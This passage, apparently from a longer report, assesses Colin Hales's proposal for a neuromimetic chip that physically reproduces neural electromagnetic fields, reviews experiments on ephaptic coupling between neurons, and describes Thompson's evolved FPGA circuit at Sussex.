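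Hales and Ericson argue that, of the four fundamental forces, only electromagnetism can hold atoms together, join them into molecules and drive ions through channels. The strong and weak nuclear forces act only inside the atomic nucleus. Gravity, which they estimate is at least 16 orders of magnitude weaker than electromagnetism, is too weak to matter between the parts of a cell. They also estimate, conservatively, that electrons and nuclei fill less than one part in 15,000 of an atom, and they treat the rest as field. They conclude that a brain is an electromagnetic object from the atom upwards, so anything a theory identifies as the basis of consciousness must be some pattern in the brain's field.

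They extend the point to laboratory methods, since electrodes, MEG and brain scanners all measure electromagnetic quantities and magnetic stimulation alters them. Even touch results from the electrons of one surface repelling those of another. They therefore see the data that researchers have gathered for rival theories since 1990 as already being evidence that electromagnetic fields produce experience.

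This account of the forces at work in a brain is mostly ordinary physics. But solid matter resists squeezing partly because of the exclusion principle, which is not an electric force but a quantum rule that no two electrons can share the same state. Hales and Ericson count quantum rules as constraints on the field, which is a choice about how to describe matter.

The step to a conclusion about consciousness is weaker, because evidence that fits every theory equally well cannot favour any of them. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on computation already accepts that neurons compute by electromagnetic means. They can accept this without concluding that consciousness is electromagnetic, just as a programmer can accept that a laptop runs on electricity without concluding that arithmetic is electrical.

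Hales and Ericson concede part of this. They say their claim is not a theory of consciousness, and that finding the right field pattern would not explain why any experience accompanies it. They suggest that physics needs a second kind of law. Existing laws describe how nature appears to an observer, while the new ones would describe what underlies those appearances and so predict that observers exist. They give no example of such a law.

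They also have to account for unconscious brain activity, which is just as electromagnetic as conscious activity. They say it lacks some structure that conscious activity has, but they do not identify that structure. So by their own account, being electromagnetic is not enough to make a process conscious, and a chip designer needs to know which pattern to copy.

### Replicating a process instead of simulating it

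The case for building hardware rests on the argument that a computer model of a physical process does not reproduce its physical effects. A model of a kidney does not filter blood, and a model of a fire does not give off the fire's heat. Hales and Ericson think people overlook this with the brain because its product seems to be information processing, which a model also does, so the model appears to do everything the brain does. But if the tissue's fields produce experience, a model running on a general-purpose computer leaves out the source of experience, just as a model of a fire leaves out the heat.

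Simulating some processes reproduces them. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player really plays chess. People who think consciousness is a way of organising information put it in this group, while Hales thinks it is like fire, which a simulation does not produce. The comparison with fire explains his position but gives no reason to prefer it. Hales and Ericson make a better, more modest argument that nobody can know whether the model loses anything without building a version that keeps the physics and comparing the two.

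They liken such a device to the Wright brothers' aircraft, which really flew. But aeroplanes copy only a bird's use of wings to produce lift, not its feathers or flapping. The Wrights could work out what to keep because they could measure lift in a wind tunnel. No instrument measures consciousness, so a chip designer has no comparable way to learn which features of a neuron are needed for it.

The circuits in existing neuromorphic chips carry out a model of neural signalling. In *Neuromorphic Chips*, a reply to a question on a mailing list, Hales (2022) says these chips use none of the brain's signalling physics. He proposes a neuromimetic chip, which would produce the same kind of fields as neural membrane directly, without using a model.

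Some artificial neurons, such as the solid-state neurons of Morris, Donati and colleagues (2019), already closely match the voltages of living ones. In mailing-list posts in May 2015, Hales argued that replicating voltages does not replicate fields, because the same voltages can occur with infinitely many fields. For example, a membrane 5 nanometres thick with 70 millivolts across it has an average internal field of 14 million volts per metre. If a chip puts the same 70 millivolts across a gap of 50 micrometres, the field is 1,400 volts per metre, ten thousand times weaker, but a voltmeter gives the same reading in both cases.

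Hales attributes this ambiguity to gauge invariance, which instead allows different potentials to describe the same field. In a quasi-static system, the electric field is the slope of the potential, so the potential at every point determines the field. The ambiguity arises because a circuit matches the neuron's voltage at only a few points. Hales's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. A chip that matched the voltage at enough points in space would also match the electric field, so neuromorphic and neuromimetic chips differ in how much spatial detail they reproduce.

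Hales thinks neuroscientists discard an enormous amount of detail when they reduce a neuron's activity to spikes. In May 2025 he discussed his work with Tam Hunt, a philosopher who also favours field theories. Hunt estimated in *Can computers ever be conscious?* that the brain's field could hold 125 billion times more information than neural firing does. He got this figure by cubing 5,000, an estimate of how many times faster influences travel through the field than through neural firing. Hales agreed, and added that the discarded structure spans six orders of magnitude in size.

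However, a faster field only delivers the same information sooner. The brain's field is determined by the currents and charges that produce it, so it cannot hold more independent information than they do. Hales is right that a list of spike times leaves out most of what happens at a membrane, but the rest is in the arrangement and timing of the membrane's currents, which a detailed enough simulation can also describe.

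### Which currents produce the field

To copy the brain's field, Hales has to know what generates it, and most of his scientific publications concern this question. Hales, Grayden and Quiney (2011), in *The Electric Field System of a Macular Ion Channel Plaque*, used a supercomputing grant to study the electric field of a localised patch of ion channels. They thought the most plausible origin of the brain's field was currents flowing together through the membrane, but noted that the question was unsettled. Hales (2014) turned his doctoral research into a journal paper on the field's origins.

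In *The relationship between local field potentials (LFPs) and the electromagnetic fields*, Hales and Pockett (2014) traced the voltages that electrodes record to the electric and magnetic fields that produce them. They warned that engineers are "pulling unmarked levers" when they build implants to manipulate these voltages without knowing their origin.

In his 2015 posts, Hales reasoned that the total current is the same all the way round its loop, but that ions in the fluid are spread out and collide with water molecules. In a channel they all move the same way through a pore a few tenths of a nanometre wide, 10,000 to 50,000 times faster. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, depend on the density of charge and current, so he concluded that the short stretch through the membrane dominates the field.

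That conclusion holds best very close to the pore. Further away, a stretch of current contributes to the field in proportion to the current multiplied by its length, because narrowing the path raises the current density by the same factor as it reduces the cross-section. A current of 1 nanoampere crossing a 5-nanometre membrane contributes 1/20,000 as much as the same current flowing 100 micrometres along a dendrite, one of the neuron's input branches. The standard explanation of MEG relies on these longer currents inside the cell. Hales dismisses them because the ions move in random directions, but the random motions average out, leaving a slow net drift that is the current.

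This disagreement affects what the chip has to contain. If Hales is right, a designer can concentrate on artificial channels. But under the standard account, a chip that copied the channels without the long loops of current around them would lack most of the field that reaches beyond a single cell.

Hales also speculated in 2015 that a channel's magnetic field helps to open neighbouring channels and so keeps a spike moving along the axon. This is unlikely, because even a current of 1 nanoampere in a long straight wire would produce a magnetic field of about 0.2 nanotesla 1 micrometre away, 250,000 times weaker than the Earth's.

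His work on how one neuron's field affects another is more relevant to the chip. In his doctoral research, he modelled the axon hillock, where a spike usually begins, and the effect of one hillock's field on another. Depending on how the cells are arranged, the first cell's field makes the second more or less likely to fire. The effect is strongest when the two line up and slight when they are at right angles.

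Hales calculated in 2015 that tens of thousands of cells within a radius of 500 micrometres could together produce a field strong enough for the cells to affect one another. A sphere of that size holds about 26,000 cells at the density he gives for the cortex, 50,000 per cubic millimetre. The strength of their combined field would depend on how synchronised their firing was.

### From equations to a foundry

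In the process Hales and Ericson outline, the designer specifies the charges and currents of a piece of neural membrane and uses Maxwell's equations to compute the fields that a chip with matching sources would produce. This simulation is only for design. The designer then sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order, and the finished chip generates the fields physically. The fields add together and act on the chip's components without any program calculating the result.

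They say that foundries now routinely make features of about 5 nanometres, which they could not do thirty years ago. But "5-nanometre" is the name of a generation of manufacturing processes, in which neighbouring transistors are roughly 50 nanometres apart. Chipmakers can lay down insulating films only a few nanometres thick, so a foundry could match the thickness of a membrane more easily than the fine detail across its surface.

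Hales would use electrons instead of ions to carry charge, since Maxwell's equations apply equally to both. He would also leave out the randomness of real ion channels. These open and close unpredictably, and he estimates that a membrane needs about ten channels close together to behave regularly, whereas an engineered current could be regular from the start.

Hales describes an active patch of membrane as a capacitor that discharges and then recharges. The discharge produces a brief field, and fields from elsewhere help determine when the discharge happens. The field would act along the membrane, where one patch would set off the next, as in a travelling spike. It would also act sideways through the surrounding material, shifting the timing of other neurons, which is called ephaptic coupling. In 2015 he wrote that he hoped to build hardware that did both.

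His 2020 preprint, *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the chip as a kind of inorganic artificial brain tissue and predicts that a large enough version would produce electromagnetic signals like those recorded by EEG or MEG. Engineers could test this by placing sensors near the chip, without taking any view on consciousness.

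The materials make the copying harder than the equations suggest. Brain tissue conducts, and a current source within it produces a potential of I / (4πσr). The wires of a chip are embedded mostly in insulating glass, where a fixed charge Q produces a potential of

φ = Q / (4πεr)

Here ε is the glass's permittivity, which measures how much it weakens electric fields. Both potentials fall off with distance in the same way, so charges on a chip could reproduce the pattern that currents make in tissue. The charge needed to match a current I is Q = εI/σ. But for a current of 1 nanoampere in brain tissue and a chip insulated with silicon dioxide, that charge is only about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or seven-tenths of an electron's charge. A single electron trapped in the glass would therefore affect the potential more than the copied source would, and chips ordinarily contain many trapped charges. Nearby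 metal wires would also distort the pattern.

A designer could avoid the noise by making every charge a thousand times larger. The field would keep its shape but be a thousand times stronger than the brain's, and Hales's starting claim does not specify whether the field's strength matters.

### The scaled-up membrane patch

When the paper with Ericson appeared in June 2022, Hales (2022) announced that he was at the University of Melbourne building the chip it described. He predicted that the chip would have artificial general intelligence, "because it can't be anything else".

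Two months later, he wrote that he was building a version of one patch of membrane at more than 50,000 times life size, with "one big ugly 'ion channel'" in the middle. Its field would have the voltages that neuromorphic chips only model, and he wrote that such fields, nested inside one another, would literally "compute cognition". He was then calibrating the equipment that would position a sensor around the patch. He expected that before the year ended he would settle the argument over whether brain models are enough.

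By May 2025, he had not reported such a result. In the interview with Hunt, he held up a copper and plastic prototype, 20,000 times life size, and said it had taken two years to be able to make it. He and his colleagues had used this early test piece, which lacked the ion-channel assembly, to measure leakage and capacitance. He said that selling chips within five years was "never going to happen" because he lacked the money, and that he only wanted to get the work started.

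The University of Melbourne staff profile *Dr Colin Hales* listed him in May 2026 as an honorary fellow with 15 scholarly works and no projects. None of the works it displayed reported a device. Web searches in December 2026 found no published measurements from the patch at either scale, so the chip remained a proposal six years after the preprint promised prototype results "over the coming years".

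Working at a large scale makes sense as a first step because sensors can fit around the patch and measure its field directly. At 50,000 times life size, a 5-nanometre membrane becomes a quarter of a millimetre thick. If the patch keeps the neuron's 70 millivolts, the field inside the membrane is 50,000 times weaker than in a real one. Matching the real strength would take about 3,500 volts and produce a field more than four times the strength at which air sparks. At 70 millivolts, the quasi-static field still has the same shape as the neuron's, so measurements could show whether Hales had calculated that shape correctly.

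The copper-and-plastic prototype could not show that fields compute, because it copies only the passive part of a membrane, an insulator between two conductors. It lacks the channel that would let the membrane react to a field, as the detectors do in McFadden's design. A test of Hales's idea therefore needs at least two patches with field-sensitive channels, to see whether one changes its timing when the other fires.

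### Which scale to copy

Hales and Ericson describe the brain as one electromagnetic object with structure spanning seven to eight orders of magnitude, from nanometres at the membrane to centimetres of tissue. Their claim that everything in the brain is field applies equally at every scale, so it gives a designer no reason to reproduce the membrane's field rather than the fields inside its molecules or the averaged field that an EEG records.

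An inorganic chip cannot match the fields of neural tissue at every scale. It is made mainly of silicon, oxygen and metal, while neural membrane consists of fats and proteins in salt water, so the fields within and between their atoms are quite different. If consciousness depends on those atomic-scale fields, even a perfect neuromimetic chip would lack it. If it depends only on which neurons fire and when, a neuromorphic chip might be enough. Hales's chip is the right thing to build only if consciousness depends on structure too fine for voltage models to capture but coarse enough for copper and silicon to reproduce.

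Hales chose that range because the membrane's field can influence other cells. This influence explains why the field might matter for signalling, but it does not show that experience depends on the field. Hales and Ericson say they are not choosing among the candidate correlates.

Hales answers that experiment has to decide. In 2015 he wrote that he was building what the brain does and that "If I found anything different I'd be building that instead." He told Hunt, "we have to build it to prove it". This is reasonable for signalling, since engineers could build a replica and a simulation of the same circuit and compare their behaviour. If the two behaved alike, Hales would have to give up the claim that the field has effects that models miss. If they behaved differently, researchers could vary the chip's structure to find out which details cause the difference.

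The answer is less useful for questions about consciousness. The day Hales described his patch, Brent Allsop (2022) asked in *Neuromorphic Chips* whether the device would reveal anything about what experience is like, such as the redness of red, or only about cognition. Measurements of a field and of the signals it influences would look the same whether or not the device felt anything. Hales's claim also does not specify a scale, so no single failure would count against it. If a chip seemed not to be conscious, he could reply that it had copied the wrong scale.

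Hales has become cautious on this point. He told Hunt that he and his colleague Peter Kitchener talk about robots with inorganic brain tissue and "never talk about consciousness", because nobody can yet make solid claims about a robot's experience and because the subject still puts funders off. When Hunt pointed out that Hales's papers imply that such chips would have some form of experience, Hales agreed.

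Hales thinks that nature used first-person experience to let animals deal with novelty, and that machines without it will always have an observable deficit in behaviour. He defines intelligence as acquiring a new capability without help, and in 2025 he put the amount of it in existing AI at "numerically zero". Digital systems have since disproved long-standing mathematical conjectures, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Hales could answer that these systems got their abilities from training and did not acquire them on their own. To make his prediction testable, he would then need to specify a task that a field chip could learn by itself and a digital system could not.

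Hales acknowledges that building the chip to test his idea also carries an ethical risk. If he is right, the first successful device might be able to suffer, and its makers would learn this only after building it. He compared this to the situation of the physicists who could prove that an atomic bomb would work only by building one, though he considers his own project easier to control.

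## Human neurons on a chip that influence each other through their fields

Living neurons can respond to each other's fields, but Hales has not yet shown one patch of artificial membrane responding to the field of another. His chip and McFadden's hybrid computer both depend on this effect, called ephaptic coupling, being strong enough to change what a circuit does. This is hard to test because neurons close enough to share a field usually also have synapses with each other.

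### Four axons in one channel

Striebel, Habibey and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Human Neural Circuits Printed with Single-Cell Precision*, built small circuits one neuron at a time. They used human stem cells that they could turn into neurons within four days, and placed each cell in its own well in a thin sheet of silicone rubber with a glass micropipette. Channels 5 micrometres high led out of the wells, high enough for axons but too low for cell bodies. The sheet lay on a grid of 60 electrodes, and filling 16 wells took about 20 minutes.

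Isolated neurons die easily, but with a mixture of protective chemicals, about 62.5% were still alive 28 days after placement. The first design was a Y-shaped circuit for three neurons, and 13 of the 40 circuits were complete and ready for experiments after about three weeks.

To study fields, the team used a second design that guided the axons of four neurons in the same direction and into a single channel 30 micrometres wide. They tracked survival in 16 of these circuits. Because some cells died, they could compare circuits with one, two, three and four living neurons.

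Spikes travelled more slowly when more neurons were present, in a comparison of 60 spikes from single neurons, 100 from groups of two to four, and 79 from channels that held larger populations. Spikes were also slower where the axons ran together than where each had its own channel. In one circuit, the axons were mostly separate on day 14, but by day 31 they had bundled together and the spikes had slowed. After two of the four neurons died, the spikes sped up again.

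Synapses do not seem to explain the slowing. Drugs that block the main excitatory synapses did not significantly change the speed, and neither did a drug that blocks gap junctions, which are direct channels between cells. The team never blocked both routes at once.

Activity also became more synchronous as the number of neurons rose from one to four. Spikes on different electrodes coincided more often, and the activity had fewer independent patterns. Bursts shared by all the electrodes became more frequent, and burst rates rose with the number of neurons whether or not the drugs were present.

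Finally, the team gave the circuits a series of 30 electrical pulses of 15 microamperes. Firing increased more than proportionally with the number of neurons, with or without the drugs that block excitatory synapses. Four neurons responding independently should have produced about four times as many spikes as one. Striebel and colleagues interpret the extra firing as a lower stimulation threshold, but they used only one pulse strength, so they did not measure the threshold itself.

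### How strong the evidence from the printed circuits is

Striebel and colleagues report the direction and statistical significance of these changes but give no average speeds in their text. Their significance tests treat each spike as a separate observation, although spikes from the same circuit are likely to resemble one another. The burst analysis lists 48, 79 and 52 circuits with two, three and four neurons, respectively. These totals far exceed the 16 circuits whose survival the team tracked, so the analysis probably counts the same circuits on different days. Both practices can make a result look more certain than it is.

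Another weakness of the synchrony results is that the team's software could not match spikes to individual neurons, so they analysed all the spikes at each electrode together. They defined a burst as at least three spikes with gaps of no more than 10 milliseconds. Even neurons that did not influence one another would sometimes produce bursts by chance, at a rate that rises with roughly the cube of the total firing rate. Four independent neurons would therefore produce about 64 times as many chance bursts as one neuron, though these would still be rare at the low firing rates in these circuits. A fair comparison would overlay recordings from separate single-neuron circuits and apply the same measures.

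Standard theory does predict slower spikes. When N neighbouring axons fire together, their return currents share the same fluid, and the speed v becomes

v ∝ 1 / √(rᵢ + N rₑ)

Here rᵢ is the resistance per unit length inside one axon and rₑ is that of the shared fluid. The less fluid there is, the larger the effect. Striebel and colleagues estimate that four axons, each 1 micrometre across, fill only about 2% of the channel. With typical conductivities, rₑ is then about 0.4% of rᵢ, so spikes should travel only about 0.5% slower when four axons fire together than when one fires alone. This would delay a spike travelling at half a metre per second by less than 10 microseconds over 800 micrometres.

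An effect that small would be very hard to detect in samples of this size. Field coupling can explain the slowing only if the axons are packed so tightly that current between them cannot easily escape into the rest of the channel. The team did not measure the gaps between axons or the field within them.

The gaps also matter for the main rival explanation, that ions from repeated spikes build up outside the axons and slow their conduction. Striebel and colleagues think this is unlikely because the channel is almost all fluid, but ions could still collect in narrow gaps. They also cite a study in which adding axons to a channel did not slow conduction, but that result counts equally against ion build-up and slowing by fields.

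The experiment on the Bonn circuits had no control that cancelled or shielded the field while keeping the wiring the same. Using fewer neurons weakened the field but also changed the wiring. A simulation can remove the field's effect alone. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* describes a model of 100 packed axons in which doing so made the spikes less synchronous.

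This kind of coupling is also not yet computation. Striebel's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Engineering Human Neural Circuits with Single-Cell Precision*, includes the same experiment and an attempt to teach other cultured networks a classification task through repeated electrical stimulation. Those networks' activity became more coherent, but Striebel saw no signs of learning.

### Fields that shift the timing of spikes

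A 2011 experiment on slices of rat cortex shows more clearly what a field of known strength does to a neuron. The researchers blocked the synapses with drugs and created the field by passing an alternating current through a fine electrode 50 to 150 micrometres from a cell. Up to 11 other electrodes recorded the voltage inside and outside the cell.

A field of about 3 millivolts per millimetre changed the voltage across the membrane by about 0.16 millivolts. None of the fields could make a resting neuron fire. When the researchers injected a steady current that made the cells fire two to four times a second, the field did not change the number of spikes but shifted their timing, so that they tended to occur at a particular point in the field's cycle.

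A weak field shifts a neuron's firing time more when the neuron is approaching its threshold slowly. If the neuron's voltage rises by 10 millivolts in 100 milliseconds, an extra half millivolt makes it fire 5 milliseconds sooner. If the same rise takes 10 milliseconds, the neuron fires only half a millisecond sooner.

At one cycle per second, a field of 0.74 millivolts per millimetre was enough to produce a detectable effect, but at 30 cycles per second the field had to be 5.58 millivolts per millimetre. The spikes followed the field's cycle only loosely. On a scale from 0, where spikes are spread evenly over the cycle, to 1, where they all fall at the same point, the value was 0.046 for the weakest field and 0.145 for the strongest.

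A single neuron can hardly detect such a weak signal, partly because of its own electrical noise. The voltage of these cells fluctuates by 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts even without input from synapses, which is more than most of the shifts the fields caused. McFadden compares the field's effect with thermal fluctuations of about 13 microvolts, but the noise from channels opening and closing is much larger. A group of neurons can detect the signal because the field pushes them all the same way while their noise is independent. If 100 neurons each have 0.3 millivolts of noise, the noise in their average is only 0.03 millivolts, well below a shared shift of 0.16 millivolts. The researchers found the same preferred timing in four neighbouring neurons that they recorded together.

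### Activity that crosses a cut

In the 2011 experiment, the field came from an electrode. Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, asked whether a field produced by neurons could activate other neurons. In slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, they studied slow waves like those of deep sleep. The waves travelled at about 0.1 metres per second, and blocking chemical synapses and gap junctions did not change their speed.

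In *Neural WiFi*, Durand describes the tests his laboratory at Case Western Reserve University used to find the cause. In the strongest test, sensors measured the field at one place in the tissue, and a circuit held it at zero by generating an opposing field. The waves stopped at that place. Durand puts the tissue's own fields at 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre, and imposed fields of the same size changed the speed of the waves.

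Durand's team then cut the slices all the way through, which severed every axon and synapse. The waves still crossed when the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres. The field crosses such a gap almost instantly, so the waves' speed of 0.1 metres per second must mostly reflect the time each group of neurons takes to respond and produce its own field.

*Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* describes waves too weak to make neurons fire that also crossed a complete cut, at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second. At 50 cycles per second and 0.12 metres per second, such a wave has a wavelength of 2.4 millimetres. These waves could interfere inside a brain, like McFadden's ripples on a pond, although the electromagnetic field itself has no wavelength that short. The wave is a pattern of excited cells, which the field passes from one group to the next.

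The hippocampus suits field effects because its large cells are parallel and close together. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) instead studied the cortex in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, and measured the neurons' own field directly. They cut slices of visual cortex in two and pushed the halves back together. Activity triggered in one half produced a signal of about 530 microvolts there. Across the cut, they measured 6.7 microvolts at 1.5 millimetres and 3.5 microvolts at 3 millimetres. The signal also crossed a thin Teflon barrier, which ruled out leaking chemicals as the cause.

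Rebollo and colleagues then sped up or slowed down the rhythm in one half of each slice. The rhythm in the other half shifted in the same direction in 10 of 16 slices, but this took about 17 seconds and the two rhythms did not match exactly. The researchers also turned one half upside down so that its layers ran the opposite way. The field still crossed the cut but no longer changed the rhythm in the three slices they tested, so the field's direction matters as well as its strength.

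This is good evidence that neurons' own fields can influence other neurons in a slice. The evidence comes from slow rhythms that involve most of the cells at once, and in the cortex the fields changed the pace of the rhythm gradually. A brain uses much more varied signals, and in an intact animal the ordinary connections that a slice has mostly lost might overwhelm such a weak influence.

### What a designer can take from the measurements

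The response of a neuron to a uniform field is roughly

ΔV = s × E × cos θ

Here ΔV is the change in voltage at the cell body, E is the field in millivolts per millimetre, θ is the angle between the field and the long axis of the cell, and s is the sensitivity in millimetres. *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Accelerates Human Sleep Homeostasis* gives a typical s of 0.2 for pyramidal cells in the rat hippocampus, and *Extending Integrate-and-Fire Model Neurons* gives about 0.3 for slow fields. The dependence on angle comes from *Multi-scale model of axonal and dendritic polarization by transcranial direct current stimulation*, where simulated pyramidal cells responded most when the field ran along their length.

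The 2011 experiment implies a much lower value, about 0.05, since 3 millivolts per millimetre produced only 0.16 millivolts. Its field came from a tiny electrode and weakened sharply along the cell, whereas a uniform field acts on the cell's whole length. A device that produced very local fields would therefore need to make them stronger.

*Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* collects measurements of natural field strengths during various brain rhythms. Multiplying them by 0.2 and 0.3 gives the shift each would cause in a cell aligned with the field.

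| Rhythm | Field (mV/mm) | Shift in membrane voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.5 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Slow oscillations | 1.2 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Ripples | 1–2 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Theta | 2–4 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Sharp waves | 8–14 | 1.6–4.2 |

The values for gamma and ripples are upper limits, because neurons respond less to a uniform field as its frequency rises. Theta fields match the 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre that the CEMI theory relies on. Gamma fields fall short, which is a problem for McFadden because he cites links between gamma synchrony and conscious hearing as support for the theory. If the response is proportional to the field, the 2011 experiment needed a voltage shift of about 0.3 millivolts to affect spike timing at 30 cycles per second, at least twice what a natural gamma field would cause. Large groups of neurons might respond to weaker fields, since brief pulses of about 0.3 millivolts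 per millimetre have altered the combined firing of cells in rat hippocampus.

Distance limits coupling more severely. Rebollo and colleagues found that the potential fell roughly with the square of the distance, as a dipole's does, so the field falls roughly with the cube. If a group of neurons produces a field of 4 millivolts per millimetre at a distance of half a millimetre, the field would be 0.5 at 1 millimetre and below 0.3 by about 1.2 millimetres. This calculation holds only if the source is small compared with these distances. The field of a wide sheet of synchronised neurons would reach further.

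Designers also have to calculate how the currents in a neuron and the field outside it change each other. In *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, Jæger and Tveito (2026) note that most models calculate the two separately, which leaves out this mutual influence. Jæger and Tveito solve for both together. A field-based machine is supposed to exploit the mutual influence, so separate calculations could mislead its designers.

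Field coupling also occurs in places that seem to have little to do with consciousness. *Fields or firings?* places it mainly where uninsulated neurons are packed together, including the olfactory nerves, the retina, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. McFadden explains the cerebellum's lack of consciousness by proposing that it resists fields. If its neurons do influence one another through their fields, coupling alone cannot make activity conscious.

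### Field patterns in monkeys holding a memory

None of the slice experiments shows a field carrying the content of a thought. The research closest to showing this used recordings from two macaques. The animals had to remember for three-quarters of a second which of six positions a target had appeared in, then look towards it. Electrodes recorded local field potentials in two connected areas at the front of the brain that help control eye movements.

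In *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, Pinotsis and Miller (2023) fitted a model of neural activity to the recordings and used it to calculate the electric field that this activity should produce, assuming that the neurons were parallel and fired together. They note that real fields would be weaker where this assumption fails. In a 2022 analysis of the same recordings, they had found that the calculated field depended on the remembered position and remained stable, while the neural activity behind the memory varied. They suggested that the field acts like guard rails, keeping the variable activity on a stable course.

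McFadden says that EEG detected these stable fields and sees them as a considerable challenge to the idea that neurons hold working memories. But the electrodes were inside the brain, and a model computed the fields from the activity of the neurons. The fields therefore cannot contain information that the activity lacks.

The field may be stable simply because it sums the contributions of many neurons. Suppose a patch contains 1,000 similar neurons, and a different 100 fire each time the monkey remembers the same position. The field a short distance away would stay almost the same, even if no neuron responded to it.

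In 2023, Pinotsis and Miller tried to show that the neurons respond to the field. They compared their original model with one in which the potential outside the cells also affected the membrane, and tested whether the field helped to predict the neurons' activity. They concluded that the field guides the neurons and not the other way round. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* calls this direct evidence that fields help to organise memory.

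However, a smoothed version of a signal can predict that signal without influencing it. For example, the average of a hundred thermometers across a city predicts the next reading of each thermometer better than any single thermometer predicts the average, but the average does not affect the temperature. The extra term also gives the model another way for activity in one place to affect activity nearby, so it could improve the fit by compensating for synapses that the original model left out.

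Pinotsis and Miller also propose that field coupling acts within each brain area, not across the whole brain. In their account, the two areas exchange information about the memory through their ordinary connections.

Durand's clamp suggests a better test. Researchers could cancel the field in one of these areas while a monkey held a position in memory, and check whether its eyes still went to the right place. If they went to the wrong place, this would show that the monkey's memory depended on the field, provided the cancelling current had not disturbed the neurons in some other way. Even then, the result would not show that experience resides in the field.

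## A circuit evolved at Sussex that used unconnected components

McFadden's suggestion of evolving field-sensitive hardware rests mainly on a 1990s experiment at the University of Sussex, in which Adrian Thompson used a selection process rather than a designer to configure a chip. Some parts of the resulting circuit affected its output even though no wired path led from them to the output.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a 10-by-10 corner of an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip with 4,096 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours in a simple logic operation or pass a neighbour's signal through. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described the circuit.

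The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz square wave from a 10 kilohertz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the corner, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the input stays high for 50 or 500 microseconds at a time. Even a signal that passed through all 100 cells in a row would arrive at most half a microsecond late, a hundredth of the length of the shorter pulse.

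### One generation

Thompson started with 50 random strings. To test one, a desktop computer reset the chip and loaded the string, which turned the corner into a real circuit. A tone generator then played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. During each burst, another device added up the output voltage over time. The computer calculated the score from these readings:

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

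Here S₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kilohertz tone and S₁₀ is the sum for the 10 kilohertz tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that copied its input would score zero. A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage.

The computer copied the best of the 50 strings unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 by breeding. It chose parents by rank, so that the best string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. In 70% of cases it cut two parents' strings at the same random point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. It then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Testing took five seconds per circuit, so a generation took about four minutes and 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

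The method depended on rewarding very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. In the successful run, the best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was copying its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

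A logic gate is a strong amplifier that designers keep at one of its two extremes. Thompson's scoring did not require this, and the evolved circuit was full of feedback loops that a digital designer would avoid. As the circuit evolved, its output went through strange intermediate waveforms before becoming clean.

### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every wired path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half the cells. He also fixed cells at a constant 0 or 1, one at a time, and kept each change only if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary, and a few of them had no wired path to the output.

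Thompson inferred that these cells were affecting their immediate neighbours. He wrote that "possible mechanisms include interaction through the power-supply wiring, or electromagnetic coupling", and did not choose between them.

Most of the unconnected cells had little influence. Fixing one of those in the top-left corner caused only occasional spikes or a slight delay, and Thompson sometimes had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes to notice any change. Fixing one cell at the bottom right, however, severely damaged the circuit's performance. That cell's own output led nowhere, but two working signals passed through it on their way elsewhere.

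### Where the timing came from

Thompson later examined the circuit again with Paul Layzell. They found that its output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and that the output reflected the length of a single pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. Yet the circuit seemed inactive during the pulse. All its gates settled within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and its power consumption fell to the idle level. A detector they built from two spare cells found no stray signals circulating. Something in the chip was therefore measuring the pulse while no gate was switching.

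The researchers traced the circuit's response to frequency back to the first ancestor that showed it. After each pulse, that ancestor oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor could not do this, although the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them changed details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

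Neither a computer simulation of the final circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips could tell the tones apart, so the timing depended on a physical property of the original chip. Thompson and Layzell ruled out self-heating. They guessed that stray capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between neighbouring conductors, was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse, but they could not confirm this.

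They had a better explanation, which was that the unconnected cells fine-tuned the arrival times of signals on nearby wires. All of these cells lay on or beside the wires that carried signals from the timing part of the circuit to the rest, where small differences in delay were critical. Changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

### Fields, power supply or heat

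A cell can change the delay on a neighbouring wire through an electric field. When the voltage on one wire changes, its field pushes charge onto the wire beside it. The delay of a signal is roughly proportional to the capacitance that it has to charge:

C = C₀ + mC₁

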